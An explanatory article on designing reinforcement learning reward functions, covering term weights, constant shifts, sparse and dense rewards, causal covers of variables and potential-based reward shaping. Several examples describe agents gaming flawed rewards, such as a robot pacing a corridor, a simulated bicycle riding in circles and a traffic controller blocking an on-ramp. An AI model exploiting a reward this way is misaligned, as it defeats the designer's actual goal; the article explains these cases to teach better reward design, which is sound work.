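# Designing Reward Functions from Domain Knowledge and Choosing the Weights of Their Terms

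## What do the terms and weights of a reward function do?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score, called the reward. The reward function is the rule that computes this score. Some tasks come with a score, such as winning or losing a game of Go. Others, such as driving a car or carrying parcels around a hospital, don't, so someone has to write a reward function for them. Most people who do this list the things they care about, find a way to measure each one, multiply each measurement by a weight, and add up the results. The measurements and weights they choose determine what the program will learn to do.

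The agent is the program that learns. At each time step it observes the state of its surroundings (for a robot, perhaps its position and speed), takes an action, and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one complete run, and the return is the sum of the rewards along it. Most tasks involve chance, so one policy can produce many different trajectories. The agent's aim is to find a policy with a high expected return, which is the average return over those trajectories. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) matches the return to utility in utility theory and, with the sign reversed, to cost in control theory.

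Many versions of the return also include a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, so later rewards count for less. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives the example of a self-driving car that makes ten decisions a second. With γ = 0.99, a reward 23 seconds ahead keeps a tenth of its value and one 46 seconds ahead keeps a hundredth, so a collision a minute away barely affects the return. With γ = 0.999, a reward almost four minutes ahead keeps a tenth of its value. Knox advises leaving discounting out of the definition of any task that has a natural end, partly because people do not judge outcomes that way and partly because a discounted return is hard to interpret. The examples below follow that advice.

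### Weights as exchange rates

A linear reward has the form

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is a reward term, one measurable thing such as metres covered or a collision in the current step, and each w is its weight. To get the return, add this up over all the steps of a trajectory. The weights do not change from step to step, so they come outside the sum, and the return is each weight times the trajectory's total for that term. Averages of sums are sums of averages, so the same holds for a policy:

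expected return = w₁ × (expected total of x₁) + … + wₙ × (expected total of xₙ)

For the purpose of ranking policies, then, a policy is nothing more than a short list of expected totals, and the weights are the prices at which the reward function trades one total against another. (With discounting the totals become discounted totals and the rest stands.)

Suppose a delivery robot gets +100 when it delivers its parcel, −1 for each second, and −c for each collision. A trip ends when the robot delivers, gives up, or reaches 300 seconds. The robot can learn two policies that always deliver. One uses a quiet side corridor, and the other cuts through the main hall.

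| Policy | Seconds per trip | Collisions per trip | Expected return, c = 20 | Expected return, c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side corridor | 60 | 0.05 | 39 | 35 |
| Main hall | 45 | 0.30 | 49 | 25 |

The hall route is 15 seconds faster than the corridor but causes 0.25 more collisions on average. The two routes tie when 15 = 0.25c, or c = 60. The robot should learn to take the hall if c is below 60 and the corridor if it is above. Since the penalty for each second is 1, c is the number of seconds the designer would give up to avoid one collision. A designer who sets c = 20 is treating one collision as equal to 20 seconds of delay, even if they didn't think of it that way.

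The +100 does not affect the choice of route, because both routes earn it, but it does affect whether to deliver at all. If a closed door forces a detour of 130 seconds, delivering earns 100 − 130 = −30 before any collisions, and giving up at once earns 0. The longest trip worth making is therefore the ratio of the delivery weight to the time weight, here 100 seconds.

This exchange rate is constant. The tenth collision lowers the return by as much as the first, and a policy that has one collision in 30% of trips gets the same return as one that has ten collisions in 3% of trips, if their other totals are equal. A designer who thinks the second policy is worse has to add a term whose total differs between the two. Any nonlinearity has to be inside a term. For example, some agents tested in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 have a collision term that is the square of the difference in speed between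 the two cars.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) gives several reasons for restricting rewards to a linear form, some of them from early work on inferring rewards from behaviour. Linear rewards keep the computation feasible, people can read them, and the terms themselves can include nonlinear relationships. Knox recommends that designers try a linear form and "stubbornly try to make it work". Language models also seem to default to linear rewards. *A BIRD's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes and revises reward code, and reports that most of the resulting programs are weighted sums and that later revisions mainly adjust the coefficients.

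### Rescaling and shifting

When c = 100, multiplying all three of the robot's weights by 10 means that a delivery adds 1,000 to the return, each second subtracts 10 and each collision subtracts 1,000. The corridor's expected return goes from 35 to 350 and the hall's from 25 to 250. Every policy's return is multiplied by 10, so the policies keep the same order and the best one stays the best. The same is true for any positive multiplier, although the size of the numbers can still affect how well a real learning algorithm finds that policy. Shi and Knox explain this geometrically. Only the direction of the weight vector matters, so a designer setting n weights has n − 1 free choices, which is two for the robot.

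Scaling a single weight changes its ratio to the others. Changing the units of a term has the same effect unless its weight is adjusted. If the robot's clock counts minutes instead of seconds, the time weight has to change from −1 to −60 to give the same penalty. A reader therefore can't interpret a weight of −1 without knowing what it multiplies and in what units.

Unlike multiplying the reward by a positive constant, adding a constant to it often changes which behavior scores best. With c = 20, the hall beats the corridor by 49 to 39. If we add +1 to the reward for every second, the 60-second corridor trip gains 60 points and the 45-second hall trip gains 45, so the corridor wins by 99 to 94. The bonus cancels the time penalty, leaving only the collisions to separate the routes.

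Larger constants do worse. With +2 a second, the robot gains a net point for every second it stays out, so it does best by waiting near the door and delivering just before the 300 seconds run out, for close to 400 points. With −2 a second, the robot loses three points a second instead of one, the two routes earn −81 and −41, and it does best by giving up immediately.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change which policies are best only because trajectories differ in length. If every trajectory lasted the same number of steps, the constant would add the same total to each and would not affect how they compare. Knox states that a shift leaves the set of best policies unchanged if, from each state, all possible trajectories have the same length. Tasks that run forever meet this condition, as do tasks with a fixed number of steps. Many tasks end on success or failure, and these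 generally do not meet it.

Two of Knox's examples show how easy the mistake is to make. An agent moves around a grid and should reach a goal cell quickly. One reward function gives 0 for a step towards the goal and −1 for any other step. The highest possible return is 0, which the agent gets by going straight to the goal. The second function adds 1 to each of these rewards, giving 1 for a step towards the goal and 0 otherwise. The agent can then alternate between stepping away from the goal and back towards it forever, collecting a point for each step towards it, and has no reason to reach it. Knox considers both functions flawed, the first because it only measures how often the agent departs from a route that the designer believes to be right. He prefers a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal, because the return is then the negative of the travel time and it is clear what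 the agent is maximising.

### A typical case: Lunar Lander

Lunar Lander is a popular simulated practice problem in which the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad. Its reward has eight terms. Three depend on the craft's distance from the pad, its speed and its tilt at each step. The Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* documentation gives the values of the other five. Each leg touching the ground adds 10 points, each frame of the side engine subtracts 0.03, each frame of the main engine subtracts 0.3, and the episode ends with −100 for a crash or +100 for a safe landing. The reward for a safe landing therefore offsets the penalty for about 333 frames of the main engine. Another version of the documentation specifies that the final ±100 replaces the last step's reward rather than adding to it.

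In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose the eight weights, then trained agents with those weights and counted how often the craft touched down with at least one leg on the pad. Two participants chose the same weights for the terms that looked most important (−1 for distance, +1 for leg contact, −10 for a crash and +10 for a safe landing), but agents trained on one set of weights succeeded in every test landing and agents trained on the other in none. The participant whose agents failed had subtracted 0.1 for each step that each engine fired, so 100 steps of thrust cancelled the reward for a safe landing. The other had set no fuel penalty. They also differed on tilt (−1 against −0.1) and slightly on speed, so the fuel penalty may not be the full explanation.

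### The reward and the task metric

The landing rate in that study was the task metric rather than the reward. A task metric is the measure by which a designer judges the agent after training. A hospital might judge its delivery robot by the share of parcels that arrive undamaged within two minutes, without ever giving the robot that number during training. The metric itself is not always the right reward function for a designer to choose.

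Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this into a formal problem. Fix an agent with its learning algorithm, a set of candidate reward functions, a range of environments, and a fitness function F that scores the agent's whole history of acting and learning. For each candidate r, let the agent learn from r in environments drawn from the range, and score the histories h that result. The optimal reward function is

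r* = the r that maximises the expected value of F(h)

Here F plays the part of the task metric, and r is only a means of getting the agent to score well on it.

Singh and colleagues' main test was a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent scored a point of fitness for each step it was not hungry, and none for drinking. But eating failed when the agent was thirsty, and thirst returned with probability 0.1 on each step after a drink. They tried 3,240 reward functions. Each function assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not, which makes it a linear reward with four yes-or-no terms. Each agent lived for 75,000 steps.

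The reward function that copied fitness most directly, positive for not being hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, 1.0 for being fed but thirsty, and 0.5 for being neither. It therefore penalized thirst by 0.04 when the agent was hungry, even though the fitness function doesn't include thirst. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst, and only a narrow range of penalties worked. When the reward for not being thirsty was too large, the agent avoided thirst but scored badly.

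A perfect optimiser rewarded only for fitness would work out that drinking makes eating possible, so it would not need the extra term. The term helps this agent because it learns slowly and has a limited life. r* therefore depends on the agent as well as the task, and weights that suit one learning algorithm may not suit another. Knox and colleagues, writing about driving, want any aids to learning kept in a separate function from the true reward, whose return should match the main performance metric if possible. The two positions are compatible in principle, but in practice most designers write one function both to measure performance and to aid learning.

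### Sparse and dense reward

Designers are most tempted to make a reward function do both jobs when success is rare. A sparse reward arrives only at rare events, such as a delivery. A dense reward arrives at nearly every step. Suppose the robot gets +100 for a delivery and nothing else, and finds the right door once in a thousand trips by wandering at random. The other 999 trips all return 0, so the robot has no evidence that one was better than another. Adding the −1 per second makes the reward dense but helps little, because every failed trip that runs to the time limit returns −300. A term that differs between good and bad steps would help, such as a point for each metre the robot moves closer to the door.

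Sparse rewards tend to match what the designer wants but are usually hard to learn from, while dense rewards are easier to learn from but may bias the objective. *A BIRD's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* presents this trade-off as the central difficulty of the field. Practitioners mostly choose dense rewards, as did 10 of the 11 participants in the Lunar Lander study. The other participant gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else, and the resulting agents reached the pad in about 17% of tests. Some of that failure may be due to the objective rather than sparseness, since a craft that lands safely off the pad still earns the 1,000 points. Most of the value of a driving trip lies in arriving, but Knox and colleagues found that 13 of 19 published reward functions for driving included hints about how to drive, such as staying near the centre of the lane.

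A hint is a term like any other, and the robot's designer has to choose its weight relative to the other terms. Say the robot moves at one metre a second and earns h points for each metre it gains towards the door, with no loss for moving away. If it paces one metre back and one metre forward, it loses 2 points over the two seconds and earns h. If h = 1, the robot scores highest by going straight to the door, but if h = 3, it scores highest by pacing the corridor until the time limit is nearly up and then delivering.

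## How is knowledge of a task turned into reward terms?

Events and outcomes that somebody can count and judge make good reward terms. A hospital porter who knows nothing about reinforcement learning can tell the designer of a delivery robot that a trip went badly because the parcel came late, the robot scraped a trolley, or a patient had to jump out of the way. The sum of the squared wheel torques is easier to compute, but the porter can't say how much is too much until an engineer explains that it stands for battery drain or motor wear.

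### Outcome terms and method terms

The porter also knows how to make a good trip, for instance by keeping to the right-hand side of the corridor. A reward for keeping right would be a method term, because it encourages a way of getting results, while a penalty for scraped trolleys is an outcome term. Knox and colleagues advise designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them", and cite similar advice in the standard textbooks on AI and on reinforcement learning.

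Rewarding a method can mislead an agent because methods have exceptions. One of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues reviewed penalizes changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving over when a pedestrian behaves unpredictably. Another rewarded a racing car for staying near the centre of the track, and its designers admitted that this made the car miss the best racing line. Outcome terms can conflict too, since a fuel penalty discourages the burst of acceleration that might avoid a crash. But the designer cares about both fuel and crashes, so with the right weights the agent's trade-offs between them are improvements. An agent that accepts more crashes to earn lane-keeping points may gain nothing the designer cares about.

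Practitioners use method terms anyway, because they often help. *PGTT* (2025), a system for walking robots, includes a term that rewards the robot when its feet follow a planned stepping cycle. On stairs 7 cm high, robots trained with this term succeeded 83.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% for robots trained without it. A second term penalizing foot contact raised success only from 82.6% to 83.4%, a difference that may be noise.

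It is less clear how many such terms a designer needs. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) write in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* that rewards for humanoid robots often have more than 20 terms, many of which prescribe how the robot should move. They used fewer than ten and still trained two types of humanoid to walk on rough ground and recover from pushes. Their short list still includes method terms, such as those for lifting the feet to a set height and keeping them parallel. They don't report a comparison with a longer reward, so the result shows that a short list can be enough but not that it works better.

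Some reward terms that seem to prescribe a method actually stand in for an outcome. A simulated motor usually doesn't wear out, so a designer who cares about wear has to penalize something that causes it, such as jerky commands. Knowledge of methods also doesn't have to go into the reward. *Incorporating domain knowledge into reinforcement learning* (Wu, 2026) describes training a policy to imitate experts before reinforcement learning begins, or starting from an existing decision rule and letting the agent learn only a correction to it.

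### From objectives to measurements

When asked for their objectives, people tend to list methods for achieving them. Shi and Knox offer a procedure for turning such a list into reward terms and then fitting the terms' weights to people's preferences. The designer first asks why each objective is important. Avoiding traffic and avoiding roadworks both matter because they save time, so the designer can replace them with "minimize time". Avoiding tolls and choosing fuel-efficient routes both reduce to "minimize cost". Driving safely matters because it reduces collisions, and driving smoothly because it reduces passenger discomfort. The designer keeps asking until the remaining objectives cover everything on the original list. This removes some bad terms early. For example, a car rewarded for avoiding traffic might take an empty road that doubles the journey.

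Each fundamental objective then needs at least one measurable variable. Shi and Knox suggest trip duration in seconds for time, dollars for cost, and a satisfaction score for discomfort. For collisions they suggest peak acceleration or jerk (how fast the acceleration changes), which seems a poor choice, since an emergency stop that prevents a collision also produces a high peak. They have remedies for three common difficulties:

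- If nothing measures an objective, break it into more concrete parts.
- If a variable isn't observable during training, use one of its causes.
- If the agent could game a variable, use several that would be hard to game together.

The measurement also has to work as a sum over time steps, so Knox recommends finding a per-step version of each outcome that adds up to its value for the whole trajectory. Trip time is easy because each step adds one unit. Peak acceleration is harder, but the designer can penalize each step by the amount it raises the highest value so far, and those penalties add up to the final peak.

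A variable can pass these tests and still misrepresent what people want. Knox and colleagues tried measuring progress to a destination as the fraction of the route covered. By this measure, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the other half before setting off, but the researchers would much rather use the second service.

### Choosing the cheapest set of variables

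This process usually produces more variables than a designer wants to measure, and many overlap because one causes another. Shi and Knox draw the variables as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect and no loops. They give each variable a cost and mark the ones that the reward must account for. A chosen set S covers a variable v if either of these is true:

- v is in S.
- v has at least one cause in the graph, and S covers all of its direct causes.

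Suppose a driving reward must account for fuel, collisions and discomfort. Collisions are rare, so counting them takes a long simulation.

| Variable | Direct causes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding | none | 2 |
| Tailgating | none | 4 |
| Near misses | speeding, tailgating | 3 |
| Fuel used | speeding | 1 |
| Collisions | near misses | 5 |
| Passenger discomfort | near misses | 6 |

Measuring the three outcomes directly costs 12. Measuring speeding and tailgating costs 6 and covers everything, because every other variable follows from them. Speeding alone covers fuel but not near misses, which tailgating also causes. Measuring near misses and fuel costs only 4, and it also covers collisions and discomfort because near misses are the only direct cause of both.

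Shi and Knox check that no cover has a lower cost by treating the problem as one of flow through pipes. They prove that a set covers the required variables exactly when every path to them from a root cause (a variable with no causes in the graph) passes through the set. Each variable therefore becomes a pipe whose capacity equals its cost, and each arrow becomes a connection of unlimited capacity. Water enters at speeding and tailgating and drains from fuel, collisions and discomfort. The lowest-cost cover is the set of pipes with the smallest total capacity that would stop the water if blocked, known as a minimum cut. By a classic theorem, its cost equals the largest flow that the network can carry. Here 1 unit can flow from speeding to fuel and 3 units from tailgating through near misses to collisions, so no cover can cost less than 4. Standard algorithms find the minimum cut quickly, even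 in large graphs.

The cheapest driving reward in this example therefore has no term for collisions. Shi and Knox argue that an effect reflects its causes, so measuring the causes can replace measuring the effect. That works if the relationship between them stays the same whatever the agent does. If one near miss in ten led to a collision under every policy, a penalty of 10 per near miss would give the same expected return as a penalty of 100 per collision. But an agent can change the ratio of collisions to near misses by changing how it drives. Suppose two policies use equal fuel, but one has 10 near misses and 1 collision per thousand trips, and the other has 6 near misses and 3 collisions. This reward ranks the second policy higher, even though it has more collisions.

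In one of the paper's examples, trip time and collisions affect each other, which would create a loop in the graph, so Shi and Knox keep the arrow from trip time to collisions and delete the reverse one. If trip time were the only cause of collisions in the graph, a reward that measured trip time alone would count as covering collisions.

Moving towards causes also tends to bring back method terms, such as one for tailgating, which is a way of driving. Knox and colleagues warn that strongly rewarding behaviour that merely correlates with good results can make the results worse. Shi and Knox prove that their algorithm finds the minimum-cost cover, but they report no training experiments, so we don't yet know how agents trained on such covers behave. The "why is it important?" step looks useful on its own. The graph seems safer if it is used only to spot duplicates, and outcomes as serious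 as collisions stay in the reward however hard they are to measure.

### The mathematical form of a term

The designer must also choose how a term depends on its measurement. Let e be an error, such as the difference between the speed an operator requests and the robot's actual speed, and let w be a positive weight.

A linear term, −w|e|, subtracts the same amount for every extra unit. It suits quantities that add up, such as seconds or dollars. If more is always better, the term can be the measurement itself. For example, Kimoto, Yamano and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Undulatory Locomotion of Snake-like Robots in Dynamic Viscous Environments*, reward a swimming robot in proportion to its forward speed. The legged robot in *Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions* (2025) should move at 1 m/s, so its term for speed v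 is v up to 1 m/s and 2 − v above that.

A squared term, −we², penalizes small errors lightly and large ones heavily, since doubling the error quadruples the penalty. This suits quantities such as body tilt, where a small amount is harmless but a large amount leads to a fall. However, the penalty has no upper limit, so an agent that still makes large errors early in training can receive enormous penalties.

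A bounded exponential, w·exp(−e²/σ²), pays w for a perfect match and approaches zero as the error grows. The width σ determines how close counts as close. *FT-WBC* (2026), a controller for a four-legged robot with an arm, uses this form for speed with σ = 0.25 m/s. With w = 1, the three forms compare like this:

| Error (m/s) | Linear | Squared | Exponential, σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.01 | 0.85 |
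| 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.06 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.02 |
| 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.0000001 |

The exponential is popular for command-following tasks because it can't overwhelm the other terms. But with a narrow σ, an agent that is 1 m/s off gains almost nothing by reducing its error to 0.9 m/s, so it gets little guidance early in training. For small errors the formula is close to w(1 − e²/σ²), which is a squared penalty plus a constant w at every step. As with the delivery robot, a positive constant gives the agent a reason to prolong the episode, which for a walking robot means staying upright.

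An event term adds or subtracts a fixed amount when something happens, such as a delivery. Kimoto and colleagues subtract 10,000 and end the episode if the robot exceeds a speed threshold, because such a speed means the simulation has gone wrong. An event can combine several requirements. Knox and colleagues point out that if success means arriving without a collision, adding an arrival term to a collision term may not express it. A single term that adds reward only when both requirements are met does express it.

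A conditional term multiplies a measurement by 1 if some condition holds and by 0 otherwise. *ULC* (2025), which trains a controller for humanoid robots, rewards the time a foot spends in the air only when exactly one foot is on the ground and the requested speed is above 0.1 m/s. Without the speed condition, a robot told to stand still could earn reward by marching on the spot. Language-model training also uses conditional terms, such as a bonus for brevity that counts only if the answer is correct.

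A small change in the form of a reward term can separate behaviours that a simpler term treats alike. Many robot rewards penalize the squared change from one motor command to the next. The command sequences 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0, 1, 0, 1 then get the same penalty, because both change by 1 at every step. To suppress oscillation, *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead penalizes the second difference, which is the difference between successive changes. This is 0 for the steady rise, which therefore gets no penalty, and 2 in size, or 4 when squared, for the oscillation.

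### A walking reward, term by term

*CARO* (2026) trained a four-legged robot to walk with a fairly typical reward of 14 terms. The last column below is an interpretation, based partly on *FT-WBC*'s explanations of similar terms.

| Term | Measurement | Weight | Knowledge behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | exp(−error²/σ) | 1.0 | Move as the operator asks |
| Turning | exp(−error²/σ) | 0.5 | Turn as the operator asks |
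| Vertical speed | square | −2.0 | The body shouldn't bob |
| Roll and pitch rate | square | −0.05 | The body shouldn't rock |
| Tilt | square | −0.2 | The body should stay level |
| Height | (h − 0.36)² | −1.0 | The body should be 36 cm up |
| Torque | square | −0.00001 | Motors shouldn't strain |
| Joint acceleration | square | −0.00000025 | Joints should move smoothly |
| Command change | square | −0.01 | Commands shouldn't jump |
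| Collision | number of contacts | −1.0 | Body parts shouldn't hit things |
| Joint limit | amount past the limit | −10 | Joints shouldn't reach their stops |
| Foot air time | (seconds in air − 0.5), at landing | 1.0 | Take long steps |
| Standstill | total distance of joints from a default pose | −0.05 | Rest in a normal stance |
| Foot slip | speed of feet on the ground | −0.05 | Planted feet shouldn't slide |

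Only the speed and turning terms measure what the operator requests. Five terms (torque, joint acceleration, command change, collision and joint limit) mostly protect the machine. The other seven describe good walking, drawing on experience of how robots walk badly. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025), which trains robots to copy movements, explains that its air-time term stops the feet from shuffling. Under *CARO*'s air-time term, a step of 0.7 seconds earns 0.2 and a step of 0.3 seconds loses 0.2. The published formula lacks *ULC*'s condition on requested speed, although the standstill term may discourage marching on the spot.

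These seven terms suit a particular robot doing a particular job. A target height of 36 cm would be wrong for crawling under a table. *FT-WBC*'s robot has to lean to reach things with its arm, so its tilt penalty measures the distance from a desired tilt that changes with the task. *FT-WBC* also has a term that penalizes fast movement only in faulty joints. *CARO* used the same 14 terms for every policy it compared, so its results don't show which terms the robot needed.

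### Missing and redundant terms

Leaving something out of a reward is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so the agent will let it get worse by any amount for the smallest gain in another term. In Knox and colleagues' example, a reward that includes progress but not passenger experience can produce a car that accelerates and brakes violently. *CARO*'s reward has no term for noise, so a loud gait and a quiet one score the same if they are otherwise equal.

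Wu gives the example of a traffic controller that is rewarded for average speed and learns to block the on-ramp. Suppose 50 cars are on the motorway and 10 are waiting to join. The 50 cars travel at 100 km/h if the controller keeps the others out, and all 60 travel at 90 km/h if it lets them in. If the average includes only cars on the motorway, blocking the ramp earns a reward of 100, compared with 90 for letting the cars in. If the average also includes the waiting cars at a speed of zero, the reward for blocking falls to 83, which is less than the 90 for letting them in.

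Designers can't list everything that might matter. Knox and colleagues discuss a proposal to penalize an agent's overall impact on its surroundings when the list would be too long, but they caution that this may have some of the same problems as method terms.

Redundant terms count one outcome more than once. Knox and colleagues describe a driving reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. Suppose the designer thinks a crash is as bad as losing $10,000, including $2,000 of repairs. If the collision term subtracts 10,000 and the repair term subtracts another 2,000, the total penalty is 12,000. The designer can't delete either term, because the collision term also covers harm to other people and the repair term also covers ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into parts and removing the part for repairs. The collision term then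 subtracts 8,000 and the repair term subtracts 2,000.

Overlapping terms can be hard to spot in a long reward. *FT-WBC* has one term for the squared speed of any foot on the ground and another for the squared horizontal speed of the same feet, so a sliding foot counts under both. Their weights are 4.0 and −0.04. A positive weight on the first term would reward sliding, but the paper describes both terms as penalties, so the sign is probably a misprint or a matter of convention. If the true weight is −4.0, the second term adds only 1% to the penalty for sliding, and removing it would make almost no difference.

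## When can a hint be rewarded without changing which behaviour is best?

The grid agent that earned a point for each step towards its goal could collect points forever by stepping away and back. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) ran into the same problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, when they trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and earned reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal.

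Their hint was a form of reward shaping, which means adding reward to guide learning rather than to describe what the designer wants. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, simplifies the problem to a row of four positions with the goal just after the last one. The rider loses 1 point for each move along the row and earns 100 for the final move into the goal. A rider who goes straight to the goal makes three moves along the row before entering it, for a total of 100 − 3 = 97 points. If the designer adds 3 points for every forward move along the row, each of those moves earns 2 points and each move back still loses 1. The rider then gains 1 point every time it moves forward and back, and can keep doing so forever.

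The remedy is to subtract the 3 points whenever the rider moves back. Klassen does this by assigning values of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to the four positions and 9 to the goal, then setting the reward for each move to the change in value.

| Route | Task reward only | +3 for each forward move | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One move back on the way | 95 | 107 | 104 |
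| Ten moves back on the way | 77 | 116 | 86 |

The one-sided hint makes the longest route the best of the three. Rewarding the change in value adds exactly 9 points to every route, so the order stays the same as under the task reward.

### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works for any task and any set of values. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which assigns a number to each state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

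F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The policies that are best with this extra reward are the same ones that are best without it.

To see why, add up the extra reward over three steps, discounting each one:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and the total over T steps is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero where the episode ends, this leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent started, not on what it did. In a task that runs forever, γᵀ shrinks towards zero and the result is the same. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the whole ranking of policies stays the same.

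The γ in the formula matters. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a designer leaves it out of the formula, rewarding Φ(s′) − Φ(s). A move that raises the potential by 3 gives a reward of 3, and moving back a step later gives a penalty of 3, discounted to 3 × 0.9 = 2.7. The agent gains a net 0.3 and can repeat the loop for more.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) compares the two kinds of hint experimentally. An agent had to cross a small grid to a goal through the only opening in a wall or a line of lava. It learned with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. One version of the hint rewarded every reduction in straight-line distance to the goal and did not penalise increases. None of the 20 agents trained this way learned the task, and almost all of their test episodes contained loops. Stepping back and forth between two cells forever could earn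 up to about 2 points of discounted reward, compared with less than 1 for reaching the goal. When the same distances were used as a potential, final success averaged 97% with the wall and 61% with the lava.

### Is any other form safe?

A hint in another form can be harmless in a particular task. At 1 point for each metre gained, the delivery robot still went straight to the door, because pacing would have lost more points to the time penalty than it gained from the hint. But if the designer cuts the time penalty to 0.25 points a second, the robot loses 0.5 points and gains 1 each time it moves a metre back and a metre forward, so the same hint now keeps it pacing.

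Ng and colleagues showed that the potential form is necessary unless the designer assumes something more about the task, because any other added reward may make a poor policy look best. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* call this a partial converse because the proof also relies on an assumption about which transitions between states are possible. More changes are safe for a single task that the designer knows fully, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out which ones. People who need reinforcement learning rarely know the task that well.

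### Turning knowledge into a potential

The ideal potential is the highest expected return the agent could get from each state, written V*. With this potential, the best action in any state has an average shaped reward of zero and every other action has a lower one, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. Nobody knows V* before training, but a rough estimate is often easy to write down.

Klassen describes two estimates from the original experiments. In the first, an agent crosses a grid at a cost of 1 point per step, and each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. An attempted move towards the goal therefore gains about 0.8 cells. From 20 cells away the trip should take about 25 steps, so the potential is −25, and in general it is minus the distance divided by 0.8. In the second, the agent must collect four flags in order before going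 to the goal. If it has collected n flags, and t is an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal, the potential is

Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

With t = 50, this potential starts at −45 and rises by 10 with each flag. The 0.5 amounts to assuming that the agent is halfway to its next target. The state has to include the number of flags collected, because a potential can depend only on what is in the state.

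A distance that ignores obstacles can be a poor estimate. In the lava task, agents whose potential used the straight-line distance did no better than agents with no hint, because the straight line often ran into the lava instead of through the opening. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried a potential based on the shortest walkable path. It raised final success from 76% with no hint to 93% when the agent could see a 7 × 7 patch of the grid, and from 71% to 89% when it could see a 5 × 5 patch. This potential needs a map of the grid, but only during training.

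The potential can also come from a model. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) gave a small model that handles images and text a description of a goal, such as opening a drawer. They asked it which of two camera images of a simulated robot arm was closer to that goal, and trained a potential on its answers. Across seven tasks, the model was right between 48% and 75% of the time, while always picking the first image would have scored 49.5%. In the two tasks where it did no better than chance, the robots still learned slightly faster than with the sparse reward alone. When the researchers added a score learned from such answers directly to the reward, without turning it into a potential, it interfered with learning in three of the five tasks in their main comparison. When they replaced the model with a program that always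 gave the wrong answer, agents trained on those answers started slowly but still learned the task.

### A potential is a first guess

Many learning algorithms keep a Q-value for each action in each state, which estimates the return the agent will get if it takes that action and acts well afterwards. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with a potential-based hint makes the same updates as one that has no hint but starts with each Q-value higher by the state's potential, Φ.

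One update of Q-learning, a standard algorithm, shows why. After each step, the algorithm corrects its estimate in proportion to this error:

r + F + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the task reward and max Q(s′, ·) is the highest Q-value in the next state. Replacing F with γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and grouping each Φ term with the Q-value for the same state gives the ordinary error, without any hint, for a learner whose Q-values are higher by Φ(s) in every state s. Given the same experience, the two learners make the same corrections, so their Q-values always differ by Φ. They also choose actions in the same way, since Φ(s) raises the Q-values of all actions in a state equally.

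This explains why even a wrong potential can't change the behaviour the agent finally learns. The potential acts as a first guess about how good each state is, and experience gradually overwrites it. The equivalence holds for algorithms that store their Q-values in a table. Most current systems use neural networks, where it is difficult to set particular starting values, so adding F to the reward is often a more practical way to supply the guess.

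### What happens when an episode ends

In Klassen's example every finished ride ends at the same goal, so giving the goal a potential of 9 does no harm. Most tasks can end in several ways, and then the leftover γᵀΦ(s_T) can favour one ending over another. On the delivery robot's long detour, delivering earns −30 without the hint and giving up at once earns 0. Suppose the destination is 40 metres away and the potential is −2 for each metre of distance. If giving up leaves the potential at −80, the robot earns 0 for giving up and −30 + 80 = 50 for delivering, so the hint has changed the best choice. If the potential goes to zero at every ending, giving up also gains 80 and remains the best choice, earning 80 against 50 for delivering.

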